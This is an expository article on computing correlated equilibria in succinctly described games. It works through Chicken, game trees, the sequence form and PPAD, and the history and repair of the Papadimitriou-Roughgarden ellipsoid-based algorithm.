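# Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Succinct Games

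## Correlated equilibrium in games written as trees

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies at random and privately recommends to each player their own part of it, and no player can gain by disobeying. A computer can find one easily given a full table of the game's payoffs. Many games have a much shorter description, most notably a tree of moves, and since the 2000s researchers have asked whether a computer can still find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning a running time of at most some fixed power of the description's length. The question was still open as of 6 December 2026. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that the problem for game trees is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player table game, a problem that most specialists think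 no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Their proof that it is equally hard covers only two-player games with a limit on the length of the answer.

### Obedience in the game of Chicken

Correlated equilibrium is easiest to understand through the game of Chicken. Aumann, who introduced the concept in 1974, used this game as an example in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). Two drivers, Row and Column, speed towards each other, and each either yields or dares. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

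| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently, possibly at random, and neither can gain by changing only their own choice. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In one, Row dares and Column yields. In another, Column dares and Row yields. In the third, each yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 4⅔.

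Suppose a mediator picks one of the three combinations without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only what that driver should do. If Row hears "dare", Row can infer that Column heard "yield". Obeying gives Row 7 and yielding would give 6, so Row obeys. If Row hears "yield", Column is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "dare". Obeying then gives Row (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, while daring gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so Row obeys. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for Column. Each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

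The two drivers' combined payoff is 10 with the mediator, 9 in either of the lopsided equilibria, and 9⅓ in the random one, so no lottery over the three Nash equilibria could do as well as the mediator.

The recommendations must be private. If Row, on hearing "yield", also learned that Column had heard "yield", Row would dare and get 7 instead of 6. In some games the mediator cannot help. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are (2,2) and (0,6) in the top row and (6,0) and (1,1) in the bottom row. A mediator who tossed a fair coin to choose between (0,6) and (6,0) would give each player 3 on average if they both followed the recommendations. But a row player who hears "top" knows that the other will play right, and would switch to the bottom row to get 1 instead of 0. The bottom row is better for the row player whatever the other player does.

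In Aumann's original formulation, players respond to private signals, with no mediator to advise them. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, retell his 1974 example, which is Chicken with a third action added for each player. A device picks A, B or C with equal probability; one player learns only whether it picked A, the other only whether it picked C. The first player dares if it picked A, the second dares if it picked C, and each yields otherwise, which produces exactly the lottery above. In general, for any scheme of private signals that the players respond to optimally, a mediator who recommends actions can produce the same distribution of play. Aumann showed in 1987 that if the players start from the same prior beliefs about the world, and each always maximises expected payoff given what they know, then their play follows a correlated equilibrium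 whether or not anyone set out to coordinate it. That theorem is one reason economists care about the concept.

### The general definition

Let μ be the mediator's distribution over strategy profiles, a profile being one strategy for each player. Write sᵢ for the strategy of player i, s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. Then μ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommended strategy sᵢ and every alternative tᵢ,

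Σ μ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over all s₋ᵢ. This is the obedience inequality. Divide the left side by the total probability of the recommendation sᵢ and it becomes the gain that player i expects from playing tᵢ after hearing sᵢ. The division cannot change the sign, and without it the inequality is linear in the unknown probabilities.

Chicken has four of these inequalities. Let a be the probability that both drivers yield, b that only Row yields, c that only Column yields, and d that they crash. Row's two inequalities are a ≤ 2b and 2d ≤ c, and Column's are a ≤ 2c and 2d ≤ b. The lottery with a = b = c = 1/3 satisfies all four strictly. The lottery with a = 1/2 and b = c = 1/4 satisfies a ≤ 2b and a ≤ 2c with equality and gives each driver 5.25, the most that any correlated equilibrium can give both. Since all the conditions are linear, the correlated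 equilibria of a game form a polytope, a convex body with flat sides, and linear programming (a method for optimising under linear inequalities) finds a point in it.

A second way of writing the definition matters more for large games. A deviation rule for player i is a function φ that assigns to each recommended strategy the strategy that the player will use instead. A distribution μ is a correlated equilibrium exactly when no deviation rule has a positive average gain:

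Σ μ(s) · [uᵢ(φ(sᵢ), s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0 for every player i and every φ,

with the sum now over all profiles s. The gain of a rule is just the sum of its gains on the separate recommendations, so if no single swap pays, no rule pays. In the other direction, each single swap is itself a rule, one that leaves every other recommendation alone. Row has four rules in Chicken. To obey always gains nothing. Under the lottery with equal weights, to yield always loses 1/3 on average, to dare always loses 1/3, and to do the opposite of every recommendation loses 2/3.

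In an ε-correlated equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε on average by following any deviation rule. Some proofs use a looser condition, which allows a gain of up to ε for each pair of a recommended strategy and its replacement. The two conditions are equivalent at ε = 0 but can differ a lot for positive ε, because a player whose rule replaces a thousand different recommendations may gain up to ε from each.

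Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. Suppose the mediator draws each player's recommendation independently, using that player's Nash equilibrium probabilities. Players then learn nothing from their recommendations about what the others will do. Every strategy that a player uses with positive probability in a Nash equilibrium is a best reply to the others, because otherwise the player would do better to move that probability elsewhere. So no player can gain by disobeying a recommendation. Similarly, if no player can gain more than ε by leaving an approximate Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by using a deviation rule.

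Every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, so an algorithm for finding one always has something to find. Existence follows from John Nash's 1951 proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler in 1989, and Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle in 1990, proved existence directly using linear programming duality.

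### Game trees

In a game tree, also called an extensive-form game, at each branching point either a player chooses an action or chance picks a branch with known probabilities. Each path from the root ends at a leaf, which lists a payoff for every player. To model hidden information, each player's positions are grouped into information sets. The player to move knows which set the game has reached but not which position in it, so the same actions must be available at every position in the set.

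Perfect recall is the assumption that no player forgets what they knew or did earlier. Cheval and colleagues define it using a player's history at a position, which is the ordered list of information sets where that player has moved on the way there, together with the actions they took. A game has perfect recall if, for every information set, the player who moves there has the same history at all of its positions. Nearly all the results on this subject need this assumption.

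A pure strategy is a complete plan: it fixes one action at each of the player's information sets, including those that the plan itself makes unreachable. The number of plans grows very fast with the number of information sets. In a simplified poker game, for example, chance deals player 1 one of a hundred cards. Player 1 looks at the card and either checks, which ends the game, or bets. Player 2 sees the bet but not the card, and calls or folds. The tree has only 501 positions, 300 of them leaves. Player 2 has one information set and two pure strategies. Player 1 has a hundred information sets with two actions at each, and therefore 2^100 pure strategies, about 1.3 × 10^30.

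Once every player has a plan, the tree and the chance moves determine the expected payoffs. Any game tree therefore has a payoff table, called its normal form, with one cell for each combination of the players' plans. The linear program for correlated equilibrium has one unknown per cell, so the hundred-card game, which takes a few hundred lines to describe, needs 2^101 unknowns.

### The normal-form correlated equilibrium

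A normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) is a correlated equilibrium of the game's enormous normal-form table. Before play begins, a mediator draws a profile of pure strategies from a distribution and tells each player their entire plan. The distribution is an NFCE if no player can gain by using any rule that replaces the plans they are told with other complete plans. In an ε-NFCE, no such rule gains a player more than ε on average.

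A player who is given a whole plan can learn a lot from the parts that will never be used. Suppose that, in the hundred-card game, the mediator's lottery recommends a bet on card 37 exactly when it recommends that player 2 fold. A player 1 who holds card 5 can then use the advice about card 37 to infer whether player 2 will fold, and bet or check accordingly. The mediator has to keep players from gaining by acting on any such inference, across all hundred cards at once. Von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, proposed a weaker concept in which the player receives each recommended move only on reaching the information set where it applies, which makes an equilibrium much easier to compute.

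A player with M plans has M^M deviation rules, so player 1 in the hundred-card game has 2^100 raised to the power 2^100. This number alone does not make the problem hard, because an algorithm need not check the rules one by one. Suppose the mediator's lottery is a short list of profiles. For each plan that player 1 might hear, a checker can find the best response by working backwards through player 1's information sets and picking the best action at each one given what it leads to. This works because, under perfect recall, choices in separate parts of the tree do not affect one another. A checker can therefore test obedience against all 2^100 alternatives in polynomial time, and the hard part is finding the lottery.

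### The sequence form and polytope games

The same independence between branches lets a player describe a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over pure strategies, without listing the pure strategies. Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that under perfect recall a player loses nothing by randomising separately at each information set. The sequence form, which Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed in the 1990s, represents such behaviour as a list of path probabilities. For each information set I and each action a available there, let x(I, a) be the probability that the player chooses a at I, multiplied by the probabilities of the player's own earlier choices on the path to I. The product excludes the probabilities of moves by chance and other players.

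Suppose a player first picks L or R, and after L later reaches a second information set with actions ℓ and r. If the player picks L with probability 0.6 and then ℓ with probability 0.5, the path probabilities are x(L) = 0.6, x(R) = 0.4, x(ℓ) = 0.3 and x(r) = 0.3. The path probabilities at the first information set must add up to 1, and those at the second must add up to the path probability of the move before it, so x(ℓ) + x(r) = x(L). Any nonnegative numbers that satisfy these equations describe a valid strategy. The player's strategies therefore form a polytope with a short description, and its corners are the pure strategies (plans that differ only at information sets they make unreachable share a corner).

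Player i's expected payoff is a sum over the leaves. Each leaf contributes the probability of the chance moves leading to it, times player i's payoff there, times one path probability for each player who moved on the way. The sum is linear in each player's vector when the others' vectors stay fixed. In the hundred-card game, player 1's polytope is a cube with a hundred dimensions and 2^100 corners, and each point in it is a list of a hundred betting probabilities.

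A polytope game is defined by this structure alone, without the tree. Each player picks a point of a polytope given by an explicit list of linear inequalities, and each payoff is linear in each player's point separately. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) represents the payoffs as an explicit list of products, each containing at most one coordinate from any player. A correlated equilibrium of a polytope game is a distribution over profiles of points, and a deviation rule may send each recommended point to any other point of the polytope.

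The sequence form turns every game tree with perfect recall into a polytope game without loss. A mediator who would recommend an interior point of the polytope can instead write that point as a mixture of pure strategies and draw one of them independently. Because payoffs are linear, each of these strategies must be as good a reply as the point itself, and a player told only the strategy knows no more than if told the point. An algorithm for all polytope games would therefore settle the question for trees, but a proof that polytope games are hard would leave it open, because some polytope games have strategy sets that don't come from any tree. Much of the 2026 work depends on this asymmetry.

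The sequence form replaces 2^100 plans with a hundred numbers, but it does not solve the problem because it describes one player's behaviour and not what a recommendation reveals about the other's. In the hundred-card game, one mediator could flip a single coin and tell player 1 either to bet on every card or to check on every card. Another could flip a separate coin for each card. Player 1's path probabilities are all one half under both mediators, and the two are indistinguishable against an opponent who plays a fixed strategy. But player 1 can receive only two messages from the first mediator and 2^100 from the second, and any of these messages could be correlated with what player 2 hears. The obedience inequalities depend on that correlation, which path probabilities leave out.

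### What an algorithm must produce

An answer to the question has to specify the form of the output, because a distribution over 2^101 profiles is too large to write out if most of them have positive probability. The simplest form is a list of the profiles that have positive probability, called the support of the distribution, with the probability of each. A polynomial-time algorithm can list only polynomially many profiles.

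That is less restrictive than it sounds, at least for finding some equilibrium. Koller and Megiddo showed in 1996 how to turn any player's strategy in a tree into an equivalent mixture of at most as many pure strategies as the tree has leaves. Cheval and colleagues use a refinement that lowers this bound to one more than the dimension of the player's polytope. In the hundred-card game, player 1 therefore needs at most 101 plans in a Nash equilibrium, and player 2 needs at most two. Since a Nash equilibrium is an NFCE, some NFCE of that game has at most 202 profiles on its list.

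An algorithm may instead output a mixture of independent mixed strategies. For example, with probability 0.3 every player draws a plan from one set of personal distributions, and with probability 0.7 from another set. Such a mixture can cover exponentially many profiles in a few lines. If twenty players each toss a coin to choose between two plans, there are about a million possible profiles. The algorithm may also output a sampling program, a randomised procedure that draws one profile each time the mediator runs it, without listing the whole distribution.

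An explicit list is a special case of a mixture, and a mixture is a special case of a sampling program (if one ignores rounding). A positive result is therefore strongest if it delivers an explicit list, and a negative result if it rules out even a sampling program. The formats also differ in how well their output can be checked. The backward calculation can determine whether an explicit list is an equilibrium. But a sampling program may spread its weight over so many plans that two draws almost never recommend the same one, and then no feasible number of draws will reveal what a given plan implies about the other players.

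The specification also includes the allowed error ε, and results in this area fall into four regimes of accuracy. Payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and N is the length of the game's description. An exact equilibrium has ε = 0. An exponentially precise one has an ε such as 2^(−N), which takes only about N binary digits to write, so an algorithm may have to get N digits right. At inverse-polynomial accuracy, ε shrinks like 1/N or 1/N², so a description of length 1,000 might call for an error of one in a million. At constant accuracy, ε is a fixed tolerance such as 0.01, however large the game becomes.

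A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) runs in time polynomial in both N and 1/ε. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) only has to be polynomial in N for each fixed ε, so its exponent may grow as ε shrinks. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, a running time of N²/ε is ten million steps, while N^(1/ε) is 10^30, about the number of plans in the hundred-card game. Researchers have a PTAS for game trees, which is efficient for constant ε, but setting ε to 1/N does not turn it into an efficient algorithm for inverse-polynomial accuracy.

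### The complexity classes

Complexity theorists sort problems by the resources they require. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in N. Each class contains the one before it. EXPTIME is strictly larger than P, and theorists believe that all four classes differ. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for the whole class. A problem that is hard for a class and belongs to it is complete for that class.

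These yardsticks suit questions whose answer could be yes or no, such as whether a game has an equilibrium in which the players' total payoff reaches a given threshold. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) strictly separates this threshold problem from the problem of finding any equilibrium. The threshold problem can always be solved by writing out the full payoff table and running the linear program on it. This takes exponential time, so the problem is in EXPTIME. The same method finds an NFCE, so the question for both problems is whether a faster method exists.

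Because an equilibrium always exists, NP-hardness is a poor fit for the problem of finding any equilibrium. Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD in the early 1990s for search problems like this, where a mathematical argument guarantees a solution without showing how to find it quickly. PPAD stands for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs".

The end-of-a-line problem has one point for every string of, say, a hundred bits, with arrows between some of the points. Each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops, and some points stand alone. A short program computes which point, if any, comes before and after any given point. Given the start of one line, the task is to find any other endpoint. At least one exists because the line must end somewhere. Following the arrows would find it, but the line may run through as many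 as 2^100 points, and nobody knows a general shortcut. PPAD is the class of all search problems that reduce to this one in polynomial time.

Nash's existence proof uses Brouwer's theorem, which says that a continuous map of a ball or a cube into itself leaves some point fixed. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) showed that this reliance on Brouwer is inherent for computation, because finding a Nash equilibrium to a suitable accuracy is PPAD-complete when there are three or more players. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng extended the result to two-player games. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding Nash equilibria of two-player games given as tables would therefore yield polynomial-time algorithms for the end-of-a-line problem and everything else in PPAD. Most theorists take this as good evidence that no such algorithm exists,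 but this is unproven, and the belief is weaker than the belief that P differs from NP, since PPAD could turn out to be easy even if NP is not.

For tables, finding a correlated equilibrium is in P and finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. In trees, every Nash equilibrium is an NFCE. For two players, the sequence-form methods of the 1990s placed the search for an exact Nash equilibrium, and so for an NFCE, in PPAD. With three or more players, an exact Nash equilibrium may need irrational probabilities, and in their 2025 paper Cheval and colleagues could place the search for an NFCE only in FixP, a class built on fixed points of algebraic functions that allows for such solutions. But if a game's payoffs are rational, the obedience inequalities are linear with rational coefficients, so the game always has an exact correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities, however many players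 it has. This gave reason to hope for a better bound than the one from Nash equilibria, and in November 2026 the same group placed the problem in PPAD for any number of players.

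## 1974 to 2015: linear programming, the ellipsoid method and the question left open

For a game written as a full table, a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium. It has one unknown for the probability of each cell, requires the unknowns to be nonnegative and add up to 1, and includes one obedience inequality for each player and each ordered pair of different strategies. With n players who have m strategies each, that makes m^n unknowns and n·m·(m − 1) obedience inequalities. Chicken has four of each. A two-player game with a hundred strategies per player has 10,000 unknowns and 19,800 obedience inequalities, and its table contains 20,000 payoffs, so the program's dimensions are comparable to the number of payoffs. The program can also find an equilibrium that maximises any chosen weighted sum of the players' payoffs. Leonid Khachiyan published the first polynomial-time algorithm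 for linear programming in 1979, five years after Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium.

This is a weak guarantee when the table is huge. A game with twenty players and two strategies each needs a table of 1,048,576 cells with twenty payoffs in each, about 21 million numbers, and nobody would describe a real situation that way. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, object that such problems look easy for the wrong reason, because the input is exponentially long. The linear program for twenty players has over a million unknowns but only 40 obedience inequalities, and their algorithm depends on this imbalance.

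### Does it matter that a computer can find one?

Computer scientists have used ease of computation to argue for some equilibrium concepts over others. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden quote Kamal Jain's slogan, "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the market." They reason that on most interpretations of an equilibrium, either the players or a third party must determine it, and there is no clear reason why a computer could not simulate those people efficiently. So if no efficient algorithm can find an equilibrium, people probably don't reach it reliably either, and the concept predicts their behavior poorly. Nash equilibrium does badly by this standard, since finding one is PPAD-complete even for two-player games given as payoff tables, while correlated equilibrium does well. Many game theorists also find correlated equilibrium more natural. Anagnostides and colleagues recall that Roger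 Myerson once guessed that most intelligent species on other planets would have discovered it before Nash equilibrium.

Computation matters to a mediator for a simpler reason, which doesn't depend on a theory of behaviour. A mediator who wants to run a traffic light or advise the firms in a market needs an actual lottery to draw recommendations from, and can't make any if computing one is infeasible.

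Papadimitriou and Roughgarden report that several game theorists cannot understand why computer scientists are obsessed with how hard equilibria are to compute. One complaint is that hardness results concern the worst case. PPAD-completeness means that a fast algorithm for all games is unlikely, but the hard games may look nothing like a market. This is a fair point, but it is weaker than it seems, because economists use equilibrium as a general theory without first checking that the game at hand is easy. Anyone who believes that real games are easy needs to identify which games those are, and a large part of the complexity literature is a search for such classes.

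The other complaint is that players need not compute anything. Planets follow their orbits without solving differential equations, and in Aumann's 1987 theorem rational players with a common prior play a correlated equilibrium although none of them looks for one. But Jain's slogan does not require deliberate computation. A computer can simulate a planet, and it should likewise be able to simulate whatever process brings people's behaviour into equilibrium. This reply works well for a market that settles into equilibrium over time. It is much weaker against Aumann, because his theorem assumes the common prior and does not explain how the players came to share it. On his reading, correlated equilibrium is a consistency condition on rational people's beliefs, and how long a computer would need to find one is irrelevant.

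Ease of computation is also only weak evidence for a prediction, even though difficulty is evidence against one. In Chicken, for example, a linear program can find a corner of the polytope of correlated equilibria, but that is no reason to think that two drivers will settle there. Simple adaptive rules provide better evidence, because players who adjust to their own past regrets drift towards the set of correlated equilibria. The computational argument supports correlated equilibrium over Nash equilibrium only in games where correlated equilibria are easier to find, so it needs an algorithm that works on games with short descriptions.

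### A program that must have no solution

In a graphical game, a network connects the players, and each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and their neighbours' choices. For example, if twenty players with two strategies each form a ring, eight numbers describe each player's payoffs, so 160 numbers describe the game. Its correlated equilibria are those of the full payoff table, which has 21 million numbers. A 2005 conference paper by Papadimitriou and its 2008 journal version, by Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, showed how to find one in time polynomial in the size of the short description.

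They begin with linear programming duality, which pairs each linear program with another in which unknowns and inequalities change places. The dual of the equilibrium program therefore has only 40 unknowns for the ring, and it has an inequality for each of the million profiles. Each unknown is a multiplier, a number y_p(i, j) ≥ 0 for a player p and two of that player's strategies i and j. Myerson suggested reading it as the player's tendency to switch from i to j. For a profile s, add up the gains from all the switches that the players might make there, each weighted by its multiplier:

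G(s) = Σ_p Σ_j y_p(s_p, j) · [u_p(j, s₋p) − u_p(s)].

The dual program is to find multipliers that make G(s) at least 1 at every profile s. If such multipliers exist, the game has no correlated equilibrium. The average of G over any lottery would be at least 1, but that average is also the sum, over all players and all pairs of strategies, of the multiplier times the expected gain from the corresponding swap, and in a correlated equilibrium none of those gains is positive. Conversely, by duality, if no such multipliers exist, the game has a correlated equilibrium. To prove existence, it is therefore enough to show that for every choice of multipliers, G(s) is less than 1 at some profile s.

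Hart and Schmeidler had found a way to do this in 1989, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden turned that proof into a computation. For any multipliers, the players can randomise independently so that the average of G is exactly zero. G must then be below 1 at some profile, so the multipliers fail.

To build these independent strategies, we use each player's multipliers as the rates of a Markov chain that jumps at random among the player's own strategies, going from i to j at rate y_p(i, j). Every such chain has a stationary distribution, in which the flow of probability out of each strategy equals the flow into it. Each player then draws a strategy from the stationary distribution of their own chain.

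Take a player with two strategies, A and B, and let the multiplier be 1 for switching from A to B and 3 for switching from B to A. If the player uses A with probability x, the flow out of A is x · 1 and the flow into A is (1 − x) · 3. These are equal when x = 3/4, so the stationary distribution is (3/4, 1/4). Now fix what everyone else does, and write u(A) and u(B) for the player's payoffs. The weighted gain averages

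3/4 · 1 · [u(B) − u(A)] + 1/4 · 3 · [u(A) − u(B)] = 0.

The payoffs cancel for any values, because the flow from A to B equals the flow from B to A. With more strategies, they cancel in the same way. Each payoff u(i) appears once for every unit of flow into i and once, with the opposite sign, for every unit out. Since the players draw independently, the calculation holds for each player whatever the others do, and the total is zero.

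In Chicken, suppose both drivers have multiplier 1 for switching from yield to dare and 3 for the reverse. When both yield, each would gain 1 by daring, so G = 2. When one yields and the other dares, the yielder would lose 2 by daring and the darer would lose 1 by yielding, so G = −2 − 3 = −5. When both dare, each would gain 2 by yielding, so G = 12. Under the stationary distributions, each driver yields with probability 3/4, and the average of G is 9/16 · 2 + 6/16 · (−5) + 1/16 · 12 = 0.

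The probabilities (3/4, 1/4) depend only on the multipliers, not on the game's payoffs. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour later used this in a setting where each player knows only their own payoffs. A central coordinator can run the whole procedure and ask each player only for the few numbers that depend on that player's payoffs.

### The ellipsoid algorithm against hope

The existence proof rules out one choice of multipliers at a time, and there are infinitely many choices. To get an algorithm, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden ran Khachiyan's ellipsoid method on the dual program, knowing that it would find no feasible solution.

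The ellipsoid method searches for a point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities. It starts with a ball large enough to contain some of the solutions, if there are any, and tests the ball's centre. If the centre violates an inequality, every solution lies on one side of a flat cut through the centre, and the method encloses that half of the ball in a new ellipsoid of smaller volume. It then repeats the test on the new ellipsoid. In N dimensions, each step reduces the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(5N)), which is about half a percent when N = 40. The method stops when a centre satisfies every inequality or when the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution set, in which case there is no solution.

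The method never needs the list of inequalities. It only needs a subroutine that takes a point and returns an inequality that the point violates, so a million inequalities in 40 dimensions are no obstacle. The Markov chains provide that subroutine. Given a centre y, compute the product distribution for which the average of G is zero. The inequality "the average of G under this distribution is at least 1" follows from the dual program's own inequalities, since it is a weighted average of them, and y violates it. For the Chicken multipliers above, it reads

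(3w_R − z_R + 3w_C − z_C)/16 ≥ 1,

where w is a driver's multiplier for switching from yield to dare, z is the multiplier for the reverse, and the subscripts stand for Row and Column. With w = 1 and z = 3 the left side is 0.

Because the dual program has no solution, no centre satisfies it and the run must end in failure. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden call this the "ellipsoid algorithm against hope" and use it for its record of the cuts. After L steps, with L polynomial in the number of players and strategies, the run has produced L product distributions and L averaged inequalities. If these inequalities have no common solution, applying duality again to this small program gives nonnegative weights for them such that no multiplier has a positive coefficient in the weighted sum.

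The mediator scales those weights to add up to 1, uses them as probabilities to choose one of the L product distributions, and then draws each player's recommendation from it independently. The coefficient of y_p(i, j) in the weighted sum is player p's expected gain under this lottery from playing j whenever the mediator recommends i. None of these gains is positive, so the lottery is a correlated equilibrium.

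Each of the L distributions in the mixture is a product of independent strategies, like a Nash equilibrium, but is usually not an equilibrium itself. The players follow their recommendations only because they cannot tell which of the L distributions those came from. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden remark that the product form might seem to bring a Nash equilibrium closer, but it apparently is not enough to find one.

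### Two conditions on the game

The algorithm runs in polynomial time under two conditions. The first is polynomial type, meaning that the number of players and each player's number of pure strategies are polynomial in the length of the game's description. If a player had more strategies than that, there would be too many multipliers to write down and the chains would have too many states.

The second is the polynomial expectation property, which requires a polynomial-time algorithm for computing any player's expected payoff when all players randomise independently. The coefficients of the cuts depend on these payoffs. The coefficient of y_p(i, j) is the probability that player p uses i, times the difference between p's expected payoffs from j and from i. Calculating those payoffs directly would require summing over exponentially many profiles.

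The ring game meets both conditions. Each player has two strategies, and a player's expected payoff is a sum over the eight combinations of their own and their neighbours' choices, because the other seventeen players do not affect it. Polymatrix games also meet both conditions. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game against every other player, using the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. With twenty players and two strategies each, 190 small payoff tables describe the whole game. By linearity of expectation, a player's expected payoff is the sum of nineteen expectations that are easy to compute, one for each opponent.

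Other classes need a little more work. In a congestion game, players choose sets of resources, such as roads, and the delay on each road depends on how many players use it. The expected delay depends on the distribution of the number of other users, which a program can compute by adding one player at a time. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden verified the property for nearly every kind of short game description then in the literature, provided the players had few strategies. They also knew of exceptions. If a polymatrix player receives the largest of the nineteen payoffs instead of their sum, linearity of expectation no longer helps and the method does not seem to apply. If the payoffs come from an arbitrary circuit, computing an expected payoff is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem.

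### A flaw, and a better algorithm

The recovery step assumes that the L averaged inequalities have no common solution. The 2008 proof of this was wrong.

An ellipsoid run proves only that the starting ball contains no solution set above a certain tiny volume. This is enough for the dual program because the size of the integers in its inequalities limits how far from the origin its solutions could lie and how small the set of them could be. But the averaged inequalities contain products of fractional probabilities, so their integers are far larger once the denominators are cleared. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden anticipated this problem and proposed rounding the probabilities at each step. Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm*, showed that rounding does not repair the proof, because finer rounding produces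 larger integers, which require a larger starting ball, which in turn requires still finer rounding.

They also gave a game on which the algorithm always fails if it starts from a ball that treats the players alike. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and each receives a payoff equal to the number of players who chose 1, or zero if all three did. The game is symmetric, so the ellipsoids stay symmetric too, and every cut comes from a distribution in which all three players choose 1 with the same probability r. If the other two players do this, choosing 1 instead of 0 changes a player's expected payoff by 1 − 3r². This is zero only at r = 1/√3, about 0.577, which is irrational, so a computer that works with fractions will never produce it.

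Mixing several values of r does not help either. Suppose the mediator draws r at random, then recommends 1 to each player independently with probability r. A player who hears 1 obeys only if r(1 − 3r²) is at least 0 on average, and a player who hears 0 obeys only if (1 − r)(1 − 3r²) is at most 0 on average. Multiplying the first average by 1 − 1/√3 and subtracting 1/√3 times the second shows that (1 − 3r²)(r − 1/√3) must be at least 0 on average. This product is negative for every r between 0 and 1 except 1/√3, so the mediator must choose r = 1/√3 every time. Since 1/√3 is irrational, no equilibrium of the required form has rational probabilities. Any other algorithm that works with rational numbers and mixes product distributions while treating the players of a symmetric game alike faces the same obstacle.

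For practical purposes the flaw is minor. Stein and colleagues repaired the algorithm for approximate equilibria by capping every multiplier at 1/ε, which makes the starting ball independent of the integers in the cuts. Their version finds an ε-correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game's description and in log(1/ε), so even exponentially precise answers can be computed in polynomial time. But the flaw reopened the theoretical question of whether exact equilibria can be computed in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden acknowledged the mistake in a public comment in 2010. Stein and colleagues later withdrew their paper, although the two researchers who closed the gap consider its results correct.

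Albert Jiang and Kevin Leyton-Brown (2015) avoid the averaging in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*. They start from the same product distribution, under which the average of G is zero, and fix a pure strategy for each player in turn. The current average of G is an average over that player's pure strategies, so they can always choose one that does not raise it. After the last player, a single profile remains, at which G is zero or less. They use that profile's inequality in the dual program as the cut. Every cut is then one of the original inequalities, so the integers do not grow and the original ball and stopping volume stay valid.

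In Chicken, with multipliers 1 and 3 again, the average of G is 3/4 · 2 + 1/4 · (−5) = 1/4 if Row yields and 3/4 · (−5) + 1/4 · 12 = −3/4 if Row dares, so the algorithm chooses dare for Row. G is then −5 if Column yields and 12 if Column dares, so it chooses yield for Column. The inequality for this profile is −z_R − 2w_C ≥ 1, which no nonnegative multipliers satisfy. The algorithm therefore stops after one cut, and the recovered equilibrium is the profile itself, in which Row dares and Column yields. Larger games take more cuts and usually produce a mixture of several profiles.

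Going through the players in order also breaks the symmetry that was the obstacle in the three-player game. That game has simple equilibria in which two players choose 1 and the other chooses 0. Each player then gets a payoff of 2, and a player who switched would get 1 or 0.

The new algorithm also has a better output, an explicit list of profiles with exact rational probabilities instead of the older algorithm's mixture of product distributions. The list has at most one more entry than the game has obedience inequalities, so for the twenty-player ring it has at most 41 of the million profiles. Anyone can check it by looking up the payoffs at those profiles and at the profiles that single deviations from them lead to. Jiang and Leyton-Brown made the same change to a 2008 algorithm by Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel for extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the weaker concept in which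 players learn each recommended move only when they need it.

### Why the method stops at game trees

A game tree satisfies the expectation property because, if the players randomise independently and the computer has their path probabilities, each expected payoff is one sum over the leaves. The hundred-card game has 300 leaves. But a game tree may not have polynomial type. Player 1 in that game has 2^100 plans, so the Markov chain has 2^100 states and there is a multiplier for each ordered pair of different plans, about 1.6 × 10^60 multipliers. The ellipsoid method would work in a space with that many dimensions, and a computer could not write down even the first centre.

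In the ring game, the linear program had a huge number of unknowns and a small number of inequalities, and the dual exchanged the two. For a game tree, both numbers are exponential, so passing to the dual gains nothing. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden listed this as an open problem. "Is there an approach to finding correlated equilibria in games of exponential type", they asked, and they gave game trees as the leading example. Another example was routing, where a player's strategies are all the paths through a network and the description contains only the network. They noted that no standard technique handles a linear program with exponentially many unknowns and inequalities, and they wondered what form the answer should take. They also asked how anyone might prove that no efficient sampling program exists, since the usual reductions were not designed for outputs of that kind.

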